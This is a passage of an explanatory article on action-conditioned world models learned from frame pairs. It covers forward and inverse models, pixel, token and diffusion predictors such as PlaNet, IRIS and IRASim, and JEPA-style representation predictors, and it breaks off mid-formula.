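# Action-conditioned world models learned from frame pairs, and their use in planning and control

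## What an action-conditioned world model is

An action-conditioned world model predicts what a camera will show after an action, given the action and what the camera shows now. The agent taking the action may be a robot arm, a simulated car or a character in a video game. Engineers train the model on recordings of past behaviour, and an agent can then use it to compare actions before taking any of them.

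"World model" also has looser meanings. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) goes back to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a control system has an added module that learns to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Action-conditioned models remain close to that design.

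### Frame pairs and the forward model

A frame $o_t$ is the camera image an agent observes at time step $t$. A frame pair $(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$ consists of two successive frames and the action taken between them. A robot that records its frames and actions for a thousand steps collects a thousand frame pairs, and nobody has to label them because each pair already contains the correct next frame.

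From such data engineers train a forward model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a probability distribution over the next frame,

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of frames and actions so far and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the frames that really followed. A simpler, deterministic model outputs a single predicted frame, and training shrinks the difference between that frame and the real one. Most systems first compress the frame with an encoder, a network that turns it into a representation (a vector of numbers, or a grid of vectors). Some then learn to reproduce the next image, others to predict only its representation.

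The smallest useful example is a point on a line. The point starts at position $x$, and an action $a$ moves it to $x' = x + a$. The camera shows a strip of a hundred pixels, dark except where the point is. The model receives the hundred brightness values and the number $a$, so it has to learn that a single quantity, the point's position, determines all hundred values, and that $a = 3$ moves the bright pixel three places to the right wherever it starts. If the model received $x$ and $a$ as numbers, linear regression would find the rule from a handful of examples. *Embed to Control* (Watter, Springenberg and colleagues, 2015) used nearly this setting in two dimensions. The agent chose a horizontal and a vertical offset, and the model received a black-and-white image of 40 by 40 pixels.

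### Policy, inverse dynamics and video prediction

The forward model is one of four predictors that can be trained on the same recording. Suppose the point is at $x = 5$, and the behaviour policy (whatever chose the actions in the recording) moved it right by 1 in 80% of cases and left by 1 in the rest.

| Predictor | Conditional | On the line, at $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ | $+1$ with probability 0.8, $-1$ with 0.2 |
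| Forward model | $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ | after $+1$ the point is at 6, after $-1$ at 4 |
| Video prediction without actions | $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)$ | at 6 with probability 0.8, at 4 with 0.2 |
| Inverse dynamics | $p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1})$ | if the point is now at 6, the action was $+1$ |

Zhu shows how they fit together. All four come from one joint distribution over the action and the next frame, which the chain rule of probability splits in two ways (leaving out the task, on which Zhu also conditions):

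$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)\, p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}).$$

For a step to the right, both sides give $0.8 \times 1$. World-action models, a recent family, learn the joint distribution in one system.

Suppose the recording came from a different operator, who steps left 80% of the time. The change in policy moves the video prediction to 4 but leaves the forward model unchanged. Planning requires this stability because it involves predicting the results of actions that the recorded operator seldom chose. A predictor without actions averages over the behaviour in its data, which Zhu gives as the reason it is of limited use for planning. Its advantage is that it can be trained on the vast amount of internet video that has no recorded actions.

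The true distribution has this stability, but a learned estimate has it only in the regions covered by the training data. For example, a recording that contains only steps of $+1$ and $-1$ provides no evidence about a step of $+3$.

Inverse dynamics, which infers the action from two frames, can be ambiguous. On the open line, the shift reveals the action, but with a wall at $x = 0$, a point already at the wall stays there after either $-1$ or $-2$. *Learning to Poke by Poking* (Agrawal, Nair and colleagues, 2016) gives a physical example, in which an object can appear in a new part of the image either because the agent moved or because its arm moved the object.

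### Privileged state, proprioception and reward

A simulator of the line stores $x$ as a variable. Privileged state means true variables like this one, such as exact object positions, that a simulator stores but the agent's sensors do not provide. A camera in a real kitchen returns only pixels, so a model that requires the coordinates of the cups as input cannot run there unless someone builds a second system to estimate them.

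Giving up privileged state makes learning harder. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) points out that a small network learns to drive easily when it receives hand-chosen quantities such as positions, angles and velocities. But whoever chooses the quantities may leave out something that matters. Agrawal and colleagues compared their learned models with a baseline that located each object in the image and computed a poke from its position alone. The learned models came closer to the requested pose, because the right place to poke an object such as a hammer depends on its shape, which the baseline did not use.

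Experimenters can keep privileged state out of a model's inputs and still use it elsewhere. Watter and colleagues trained on images, but they generated the data by sampling states in simulation and used the simulator's dynamics to score the model's plans. Agrawal and colleagues used a milder form of help with a real robot. A depth camera helped aim the pokes at objects during data collection, but the system needed only colour images at test time.

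Proprioception is a robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles or the pose of its gripper. Real robots have these sensors, so the readings remain available in use and do not count as privileged. The notation can obscure this distinction, because Zhu writes $s_t$ for the hidden state of the environment, while *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on testing robot policies, uses the same symbol for "robot state", an optional input alongside the camera observation.

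Many systems that work "from pixels" still use a reward, a number that scores progress on a task. Zidan and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from such scores, the usual definition of a world model includes a reward predictor. Ha and Schmidhuber's world model for a car-racing game learned from images and actions only, and the game's score went to a small separate controller that chose the actions. In their second game, a shooter, the model also learned to predict whether the player would die in the next frame, using a signal from the game rather than the camera image.

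### When one frame is too little

As *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) points out, one frame of the table-tennis video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A player who sees only that frame cannot know where to put the paddle. Researchers call such a setting partially observable because the current observation omits something that affects what comes next.

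The point on the line becomes partially observable once it can coast. Let the action change its velocity, so that $v' = v + a$ and $x' = x + v'$. A frame with the point at 5 now fits a point drifting right and a point drifting left, and no amount of training on single frames will tell them apart. The previous frame resolves it. The last displacement, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, is the velocity, and therefore

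$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t.$$

Two frames and one action determine the next position exactly.

Watter and colleagues fed the encoder two successive images of a swinging pendulum, because a single image does not show its angular velocity. A stack holds only a fixed number of frames, whereas a recurrent network keeps a summary of the past and updates it with each new frame and action. Ha and Schmidhuber tested the effect of such a summary in a car-racing game. A controller that received only the representation of the current frame wobbled and missed sharp corners, averaging 632 points over 100 tracks with a standard deviation of 251. With the recurrent summary added, it averaged 906 with a standard deviation of 21, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Adding the summary also gave the controller more weights, but a larger controller without the summary reached only 788, so size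 alone does not explain the improvement.

The next frame may be uncertain even given the history, because an object may have been out of view from the start or a monster in a game may fire at random. This is why the forward model is defined as a distribution. Ha and Schmidhuber used a mixture of bell curves so that "the monster fires" and "the monster holds still" could remain separate outcomes.

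### From Embed to Control to World Models

From about 1990, Schmidhuber and others trained neural networks to predict the results of actions. Work with camera images and deep networks followed in the 2010s.

*Embed to Control* learned from image–action–image samples, 3,000 of them for the planar task and 15,000 for the pendulum. Its encoder compressed each image to a short vector $z_t$, and a second network supplied the coefficients of a linear rule for the next one,

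$$z_{t+1} \approx A_t z_t + B_t a_t + c_t.$$

The coefficients vary with $z_t$, so the overall motion can curve while each step stays linear, a form that classical control algorithms handle well. The model was trained so that the vectors decode to the right images and the predicted vector matches the encoding of the actual next frame. Without this matching term, a predicted vector could decode to a good picture but be one the encoder would never produce, which would make it a poor starting point for the next prediction. In Watter and colleagues' pendulum experiments, the controller reached the goal in 90% of trials with the matching term and in none without it.

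The planar task in *Embed to Control* shows that a model can reconstruct images well and still predict them poorly. One comparison system learned to compress images first and then learned the motion. It reconstructed the current frame somewhat better than *Embed to Control* but predicted the next one far worse, and it never reached the goal. *Embed to Control* always reached it, at an average cost of 25.1, compared with 20.2 for a planner that had the true dynamics.

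In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, a real Baxter robot poked 16 objects on a table more than 100,000 times over 400 hours, storing an image before and after each poke. Agrawal and colleagues used this data to train a forward and an inverse model together on shared features. A forward model that learns its own features can drive its error to zero by making all features zero, a failure now called representation collapse. The inverse model prevents this because it cannot recover the poke from features that are always zero. The forward model helped when data was scarce. In a simulated version of the task, the joint system beat an inverse model alone with 10,000 or 20,000 examples, and the two were about equal with 100,000.

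The robot, however, used only the inverse model to choose its actions. It gave the model the current image and a goal image, made the predicted poke, and repeated. This greedy method could not push an object around an obstacle. Agrawal and colleagues left planning with the forward model to future work.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the forward model the central part of their system. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained an encoder and then a recurrent predictor, and added a controller of about a thousand weights. For the shooter game, they trained the controller entirely on the model's predictions and then tested it in the real game, where it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 required to solve the task.

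How well the controller transferred from the model to the real game depended on how much randomness the model's predictions included. With very little randomness, the monsters in the model never fired. The controller scored 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 scored by random play.

### Planning, training and testing

The first use of a forward model is planning. A planner proposes sequences of actions, runs each through the model and keeps the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. If the point is at 5, the goal image shows it at 9 and no step may exceed 2, the model predicts that applying $+2$ twice will move the point to 9. Usually the agent executes only the first action or the first few, then plans again from the new frame. This is called model predictive control.

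A model can also replace the real environment while a policy learns. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many imagined episodes, as in the shooter game. Zhu adds that these episodes also need a reward, either from a learned predictor or a separate evaluator.

*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, treats testing finished policies as a broadening of the field. The policy acts on generated frames, and testers judge from the resulting video whether it would have succeeded. *GigaWorld-1* uses the correlation between success rates inside the model and in reality as its central measure. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with the real-robot leaderboard RoboArena, using 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The figure comes from the system's own developers and is based on eight policies,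 with a language model as judge. It also measures only how policies compare with one another, so a model that halved every policy's success rate would have a perfect correlation but would misstate how often a particular robot will fail.

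## Models trained to reproduce the next frame

The most direct way to train a forward model is to make it output the next frame and penalise the difference from the real one. This is difficult when several frames could follow from the same history and action, and designs differ mostly in how they handle that case.

### Predicting pixels directly

*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh et al., 2015) describes networks trained to predict the screens of five Atari games. One version receives the last four frames together, while the other receives one frame at a time and keeps a recurrent summary of earlier frames. In both, a stack of image filters compresses the input to 2,048 numbers, the action transforms those numbers, and a second stack expands the result into a full-colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels.

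The action enters by multiplication. If $f_j$ are the features of the current screen and $a_l$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 for the chosen action, the new features are

$$f'_i = \sum_{j,l} W_{ijl}\, f_j\, a_l + b_i .$$

The 1 in the action vector selects a separate matrix of weights for each action, so "left" and "right" can change the same screen in different ways. Adding the action through a single linear layer would shift the features by the same amount whatever the screen showed. In practice, Oh and colleagues split $W$ into smaller matrices that the actions partly share. They trained the model on the submarine game Seaquest without labelling which object the player controlled, then switched off some of the shared factors. With only the factors that varied most between actions, the model moved the player's submarine and left the rest of the screen at its average colour. With only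 the remaining factors, the other objects moved and the submarine stayed where it was.

The loss is the squared difference between predicted and real pixels, averaged over several steps in which each output becomes the next input. Training began with one-step predictions, then moved to three and five steps, because small errors compound in a model trained only on single steps. Each game supplied about 500,000 training frames, recorded while DQN, an existing game-playing program, chose the actions, about 30% of them at random.

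The predictions looked reasonable for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game. To test whether they were useful, Oh and colleagues let DQN play on predicted frames and restored the real ones at regular intervals. When they restored real frames after every 100 predictions, DQN still scored much better than random play in three of the five games.

Squared error was a poor guide to this usefulness. A comparison network without the action input had only slightly higher error in every game except Seaquest, because the object the player controls fills few pixels. But DQN scored far worse on that network's longer predictions. The networks with the action input also had trouble with small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders. A ten-pixel bullet would cover 0.03% of the screen, so leaving it out barely changes the loss, even though the bullet can end the game.

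### Why squared error blurs

Suppose a pixel will be 0 (dark) or 1 (bright) with equal probability, and the model has to output a single number $c$. The expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12 c^2 + \tfrac12 (1-c)^2 = \left(c-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac14 ,$$

which is smallest at $c = \tfrac12$, a grey that never occurs. An output of 0 or 1 would be exactly right half the time, yet its expected error is twice as large. In general, the best prediction under squared error is the mean of the possible values, taken separately for each pixel. If a gust of wind sends the point on the line from 5 to either 4 or 6, the best predicted frame has two half-bright pixels.

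Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) make this argument in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* and add that the blur worsens as the model predicts further ahead. Training on absolute error only partly fixes the blur. For the pixel above, every $c$ between 0 and 1 has the same expected absolute error, so minimizing it can still produce grey.

Their remedy was a second network that learns to distinguish real continuations from predicted ones. This network can easily detect an average of two futures, so the predictor has to produce one of them. They combined this with a penalty for losing edges. The models were tested on clips of human activities and scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio only where something moved (in decibels; higher means closer to the real frame). Their squared-error model scored 27.6, below the 28.6 scored by repeating the last frame. The model with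 both remedies, which also had some extra training on larger image patches, scored 31.5.

Those clips had no recorded actions, but according to *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017), most real prediction tasks are uncertain even when the action is known. The paper's model takes an additional random input, and each sample of that input produces a different plausible video.

### Visual foresight on a robot

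Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, kept the squared error but changed the output. Their network predicts where the existing pixels will move, and the next image follows from that. Its inputs are the current and previous camera images, the gripper's pose at both times (proprioception) and the gripper poses that the robot will command next. The predicted image is

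$$\hat o_{t+1}(x,y) = \sum_{k,l} F_t(x,y,k,l)\;\hat o_t(x-k,\,y-l),$$

where $F_t(x,y,k,l)$ is the probability that the content at $(x,y)$ came from $(x-k, y-l)$. The network also learns masks that divide the image into parts with different motions. It receives no labels for the motions or the masks, only the error on the images.

An uncertain motion still produces a blurred image, but a planner can use the motion probabilities that cause the blur. A person marks a pixel on an object and a destination for it. The planner passes the marked pixel through the predicted motions to get the probability that the pixel reaches the destination. It doesn't use the predicted image, which serves only to train the motion predictions.

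Ten robot arms collected the data by making 50,000 random pushes among hundreds of objects. The planner looked about 800 milliseconds ahead and issued a new command roughly every 200 milliseconds, running on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. On objects absent from training, it reduced the average distance between the marked pixel and its goal from 5.10 to 2.52 pixels in 64-by-64 images. Random actions reduced it to 4.05 pixels, and a simple rule that pushed towards the goal and kept correcting reduced it to 3.19. The spread around these averages was wide, at 1.06 pixels for the planner and 1.68 for the simple rule. Finn and Levine present this work as an early step.

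### The recurrent state-space model

Computing an image at every predicted step would be too slow for a planner that has to compare thousands of action sequences. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, therefore used images to train their model but not in its rollouts. Their agent, PlaNet, summarises the situation in two vectors. The deterministic vector $d_t$ has 200 numbers and stores memory, and the random vector $z_t$ has 30 and represents what the past does not determine. The paper writes these as $h_t$ and $s_t$.

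| Part | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | $d_t = f(d_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Updates the memory; the action enters here |
| Prior | $p(z_t \mid d_t)$ | Forecasts $z_t$ before the frame arrives |
| Posterior | $q(z_t \mid d_t, o_t)$ | Estimates $z_t$ from the memory and the real frame |
| Decoder | $p(o_t \mid d_t, z_t)$ | Turns the two vectors back into an image |
| Reward predictor | $p(r_t \mid d_t, z_t)$ | Predicts the task's score at this step |

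Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big( \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(o_t \mid d_t, z_t)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid d_t, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid d_t)\big)\big]}_{\text{forecast error}} \Big),$$

plus a similar term for the reward. This sum is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded frames given the actions, so lowering it pushes that probability up.

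The reconstruction term measures how badly the decoder reproduces the frame from $d_t$ and a sample of $z_t$ from the posterior. With the decoder Hafner and colleagues used, it equals squared pixel error up to a constant.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the posterior, the estimate made with the frame, to the prior, the forecast made without it. It trains the prior to match the posterior, which is how the model learns the effects of actions. It also discourages the posterior from storing details that the prior could not have predicted. On its own this term would permit representation collapse, but the reconstruction term prevents it because the decoder cannot produce different images from one constant.

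The gust of wind example shows why this model can avoid averaging even though its decoder uses squared error. During training, the posterior receives the real frame, so it can place $z_t$ below zero when the point lands at 4 and above zero when it lands at 6, and the decoder learns a sharp picture for each case. At prediction time, the model draws $z_t$ from the prior and produces one picture or the other. Separating the two cases adds at least $\ln 2$ nats (one bit) to the KL term. Hafner and colleagues waive the KL penalty below 3 nats (about 4.3 bits), so a surprise this small adds no penalty.

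Hafner and colleagues also tested whether the model needs both the random and deterministic parts of its state. A purely random state has difficulty retaining information over many steps, and a purely deterministic one cannot represent several possible futures. Across six simulated control tasks, removing either part reduced performance, and without the random part the agent did not learn at all. The need for randomness is surprising because the simulators' physics is not random. The researchers suggest that it helps because the starting situation is partly hidden from the agent, and that the noise may also guard against fragile plans.

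The KL term trains only one-step forecasts. A variant called latent overshooting also trains multi-step forecasts against the later posteriors. It helped some versions of the model, but the final PlaNet did not require it.

PlaNet plans without running the decoder. For each decision, it samples 1,000 action sequences of 12 steps and repeats the search ten times, for a total of 120,000 predicted steps. Each step is a small calculation on 230 numbers. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020), a comparison of model designs, attributes PlaNet's speed to this way of planning and reports that the other models it tested were slower to train. Training PlaNet took 10 to 20 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

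Hafner and colleagues also ran the same kind of search on the true simulator to estimate the best achievable score and see how much performance was lost by using a learned model. After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet scored 951 on a walking task, against 994 with the simulator, and 662 on a running task, against 656. The largest gap was on a reaching task, at 832 against 964. These are clean simulated scenes with few moving parts, and the agent also received a reward.

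The Dreamer agents keep this model but train a policy inside it instead of searching at every step. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) review 200 papers and measure world models against conventional simulators. They report that DreamerV2 used discrete representations and reached human level on Atari, and that DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning.

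### Frames as tokens

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, an agent that predicts frames the way language models predict text, one symbol at a time from a fixed vocabulary. A discrete autoencoder learns to convert each frame into a string of tokens and rebuild the frame from them. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the tokens of the next frame from the earlier tokens and the actions.

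The usual loss for such a predictor is $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. If one token stands for "point at 4" and another for "point at 6", the best prediction after the gust gives each a probability of one half. A sample is always one or the other, because no token stands for their average. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the parts of the frame can be consistent with one another. Detail can still disappear in the autoencoder, since the transformer cannot predict an object that the tokens do not encode. Generation time grows with the number of tokens per frame, because tokens are generated one after another.

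On a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows about two hours of play in each, IRIS had a mean score of 1.046, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. It beat the human score in 10 of the games, and those high scores lifted the mean above 1. Micheli and colleagues report that this was the best result at the time among methods that do not search ahead while playing.

### Removing noise step by step

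A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image through many small corrections. To train one, engineers take a real next frame $x_0$ and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon ,$$

where $k$ counts noise levels, not time in the video, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ rises. The network receives the noisy frame, the level $k$ and the condition $c$ (the past frames and the actions), and it learns to predict the noise. The loss is $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_k, k, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$. To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies

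$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left( x_k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_k, k, c) \right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\bar\alpha_k}{\bar\alpha_{k-1}},$$

usually with a little fresh noise added after each step except the last.

The loss is still squared error, but the final prediction is no longer grey. For the pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the noisy value at the start carries almost no information, so the best estimate of the clean pixel is ½. Each step removes only part of the noise, so the value drifts towards one side and the next estimate follows it. When $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$, a noisy value of 0.9 means that the clean pixel is 1 with probability 0.68. When $\bar\alpha_k = 0.9$, that probability rises to 0.98. By the end the sample has settled on one outcome, but the network has to run once per step.

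DIAMOND uses a diffusion model as the training environment for a reinforcement-learning agent. All three of IRIS's developers worked on it, and its paper is subtitled "Visual Details Matter in Atari".

*IRASim* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues) presents a diffusion model for robot arms that generates the next 15 frames together from one past frame and 15 actions. An action usually has seven numbers: three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. To save computation, the diffusion runs on frames compressed by an existing image encoder, which stays fixed during training. The model receives the past frame without noise, and the transformer's attention layers compare the noisy frames with it, which keeps the scene consistent.

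Text-to-video systems typically condition a whole clip on one description, whereas each robot action determines what the arm does at a particular step. Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of supplying the actions to the network. In the weaker version, a single vector summarises all 15 actions, and the network uses it to compute scale and shift values that adjust its internal features identically for every frame. In the stronger version, each action has its own vector, which sets the scale and shift for the corresponding frame in the layers that process frames individually. The layers that link frames over time still use the summary.

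The table shows both versions and an older diffusion model, LVDM, which also received the actions as one summary. RT-1 and Bridge are recordings of robot arms handling objects, and Language-Table is a simpler setting with motion in two dimensions.

| Data | Model | Closeness to real video (PSNR, higher is better) | Error in compressed frames (lower is better) | Image realism (FID, lower is better) | Video realism (FVD, lower is better) |
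|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | LVDM | 25.04 | 0.224 | 4.26 | 30.72 |
| RT-1 | IRASim, one summary | 25.45 | 0.219 | 4.34 | 29.27 |
| RT-1 | IRASim, action per frame | 26.05 | 0.210 | 5.60 | 25.58 |
| Bridge | LVDM | 23.55 | 0.216 | 10.59 | 35.06 |
| Bridge | IRASim, one summary | 24.73 | 0.202 | 10.30 | 23.03 |
| Bridge | IRASim, action per frame | 25.28 | 0.195 | 10.51 | 20.91 |
| Language-Table | LVDM | 28.25 | 0.170 | 6.85 | 24.34 |
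| Language-Table | IRASim, one summary | 23.89 | 0.203 | 7.05 | 73.84 |
| Language-Table | IRASim, action per frame | 28.82 | 0.166 | 6.38 | 48.49 |

Tying each action to its frame improved both accuracy measures on all three datasets. The gains in the first column correspond to roughly 12 or 13% less squared pixel error on RT-1 and Bridge, and 68% less on Language-Table. The Language-Table figure probably overstates the benefit, because LVDM also used a single summary and still came close to the best accuracy there, with much better video realism. Something else must have held back IRASim's weaker version on that dataset.

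Image realism got slightly worse on RT-1 and Bridge. Zhu and colleagues prioritize accuracy because the actions determine the robot's path, so a realistic video that shows the arm in the wrong place is not useful. In their tests, accuracy also matched human preferences most closely.

IRASim also improved a policy for pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. The policy proposed several action sequences, IRASim generated a video of each, and a second network scored the final frames. With 50 proposals, the overlap between block and target rose from 0.637 to 0.961, where 1 is a perfect fit. This gain required training IRASim on 1,000 extra recordings of the policy's own attempts, including failures. When IRASim had trained only on expert demonstrations, choosing among 50 proposals lowered the overlap to 0.418. The expert data contained few of the mistakes that the model had to predict.

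### For and against predicting images

The main practical advantage of a predicted image is that people can look at it. Zhu and colleagues had people watch IRASim's videos of four versions of a policy and judge whether each attempt to move a bowl succeeded. The viewers could see when the bowl slipped out of the gripper. Their judgments ranked the four versions correctly, although the weakest had a success rate of 28% in the videos and 18% in the simulator. People can't check the output of a model that predicts only representations in this way. Wang and colleagues consider this a disadvantage, because only a system that has learned to read the representations can interpret them.

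Images also preserve details that a more compact representation may lose, and in robot manipulation a small difference in contact can determine whether a grasp holds. An experiment with a real arm partly supports this. IRASim generated a video for each of 50 candidate movements, and the robot carried out the one whose last frame was most similar to a goal image. Across three tasks, the success rate was 80 to 87% when similarity was measured on raw pixels, 60 to 73% when it was measured on features from a standard image-recognition network, and 7 to 20% when the movement was chosen at random. All three tasks came from the training data, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar scenes.

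A model trained on images may not keep the details that matter. Pixel losses weight each part of an image by its area, so the Atari networks drew the background well but missed the bullets. A model of a kitchen has to use capacity on wood grain and reflections that no action affects. Hafner and colleagues themselves suggested that learning without reconstruction could help in visually varied scenes.

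A second objection is that generating frames is slow. Zhu and colleagues list the lack of real-time generation as a limitation of IRASim. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison by V-JEPA 2's developers, in which planning one action took about 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, which predicts representations, and about 4 minutes with a model that generates pixels. The gap is narrowing for some uses. The review also describes GameNGen, which simulates the game Doom at about 20 frames per second, and the Matrix-Game series, which reportedly reaches up to 40. These speeds are fast enough for a person to play, but planning requires generating many possible futures for each decision. At 40 frames per second, a single stream would need 50 minutes to generate the 120,000 steps that PlaNet examines to choose one action.

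The most serious objection is that a convincing video can contain wrong physics. In GameNGen's human study, only 58 to 60% of participants could tell real Doom images from generated ones, where guessing would give 50%, but the study measured only how the images looked. Wang and colleagues argue that these models sample from visual patterns in their training data rather than solve physical equations, so nothing guarantees that momentum is conserved or that solid objects do not pass through one another. An image may also lack information that the physics depends on, such as whether a bottle is full. In one of Finn and Levine's failures, the robot was supposed to turn a bottle, but the bottle was empty and slid along with the arm.

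A conventional simulator lets an engineer check the physics by reading out masses, positions and contact forces. Only 6 of the 163 systems that Wang and colleagues examined had an interface for querying the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. For the others, anyone checking the physics has to infer it largely from the generated images.

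## Models trained to predict the next frame's representation

A world model can also learn without predicting images at all. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, encodes both frames of a pair, predicts the second representation from the first and the action, and measures the error there. With an encoder $f$ and a predictor $g$,

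$$z_t = f(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

Some systems use absolute differences instead of squares, and many give the predictor several past frames.

The main argument for this design is that the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the example of a field of grass, where a model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every blade. A representation can omit the blades and keep the path of a moving object. For the point on the line, an ideal encoder would reduce the hundred brightness values to the position $x$, and the predictor would only have to add $a$.

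### Representation collapse

The encoder produces both the input and the target, which makes a trivial solution possible. If the encoder maps every frame of the strip to the same vector $c$, the predictor learns to output $c$ after every action. The loss is then zero, but the model cannot distinguish a point at 4 from a point at 90.

Uncertainty pushes training towards this solution. For example, if the encoder stores the position multiplied by some factor, $z = s\,x$, and a gust of wind moves the point by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability after every action, the best prediction is $s(x+a)$ and its squared error is always $s^2$. Halving $s$ therefore cuts the loss by three-quarters although the model has learned nothing new, and the loss is smallest at $s = 0$.

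PlaNet avoids representation collapse with its decoder, and Agrawal and colleagues avoided it with their inverse model. JEPA world models mostly either freeze a pretrained encoder or add a loss term that penalizes collapse.

### Freezing a pretrained encoder

If the encoder's weights never change, the targets stay fixed, and a predictor that always outputs the same vector has a large error. DINO-WM, by Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues, uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, pretrained on about 124 million images, and its training loss is the prediction error alone.

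Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, object that a world model built on a pretrained encoder, such as DINO-WM, can represent only what the encoder keeps. DINO-WM's representation is also large, with about 200 vectors per frame compared with one in their model.

V-JEPA 2-AC uses a frozen encoder with about a billion parameters, which Assran and colleagues first trained on more than a million hours of internet video without actions. They hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the representations of the hidden patches from the rest. The representations could collapse at this stage too. To prevent this, they computed the targets with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow running average of the first copy's, and they blocked training from adjusting the encoder through the targets. Maes and colleagues point out that the theory behind this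 method is limited, since in general it does not minimise any well-defined objective.

Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people remotely operate a Franka robot arm. They discarded videos shorter than four seconds, which left under 62 hours of video from about 23,000 recordings, including failed attempts. They call this video unlabelled because they used no rewards, task descriptions or success labels. The actions are still known, because Droid stores the gripper's pose for every frame as seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open). An action is the change in those numbers between consecutive frames, which are a quarter of a second apart.

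For each frame so far, the predictor receives the action, the gripper's pose and the encoder's output, which is a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. A real robot has the pose available through proprioception, but including it makes the task easier than predicting from images and actions alone. Adding the action to the current pose gives the next pose, so the predictor only has to work out how the scene will look with the gripper there. A drawback of defining actions this way is that the recorded action is the movement that took place, not the command, so the data cannot show a command that the arm failed to carry out because something blocked it.

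The training loss is the sum of two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \lVert \hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1} \rVert_1}_{\text{teacher forcing}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert \tilde z_{3} - z_{3} \rVert_1}_{\text{two-step rollout}} .$$

In teacher forcing, every one-step prediction $\hat z_{k+1}$ starts from real frames. In the rollout part, the model predicts frame 2 from frame 1, then uses that prediction to predict $\tilde z_3$. Training includes the rollout part because a planner runs the model on its own outputs, which contain errors that real frames do not. After this training, V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid.

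### Training the encoder from scratch

PLDM, by Vlad Sobal and colleagues, trains the encoder and predictor together. As Maes and colleagues describe it, its loss has seven terms:

- the prediction error
- a penalty on any number in the representation whose standard deviation across a batch of frames falls below 1
- a penalty on correlations between those numbers, so that they do not all store the same thing
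- the same variance penalty applied over time within a recording
- the same correlation penalty applied over time
- a term that keeps successive representations close together
- an inverse-dynamics term, which requires a small network to recover the action from two successive representations.

Six weights balance these terms. Trying five values for each would take 15,625 training runs.

LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues released in March 2026, needs only two terms and one weight,

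$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

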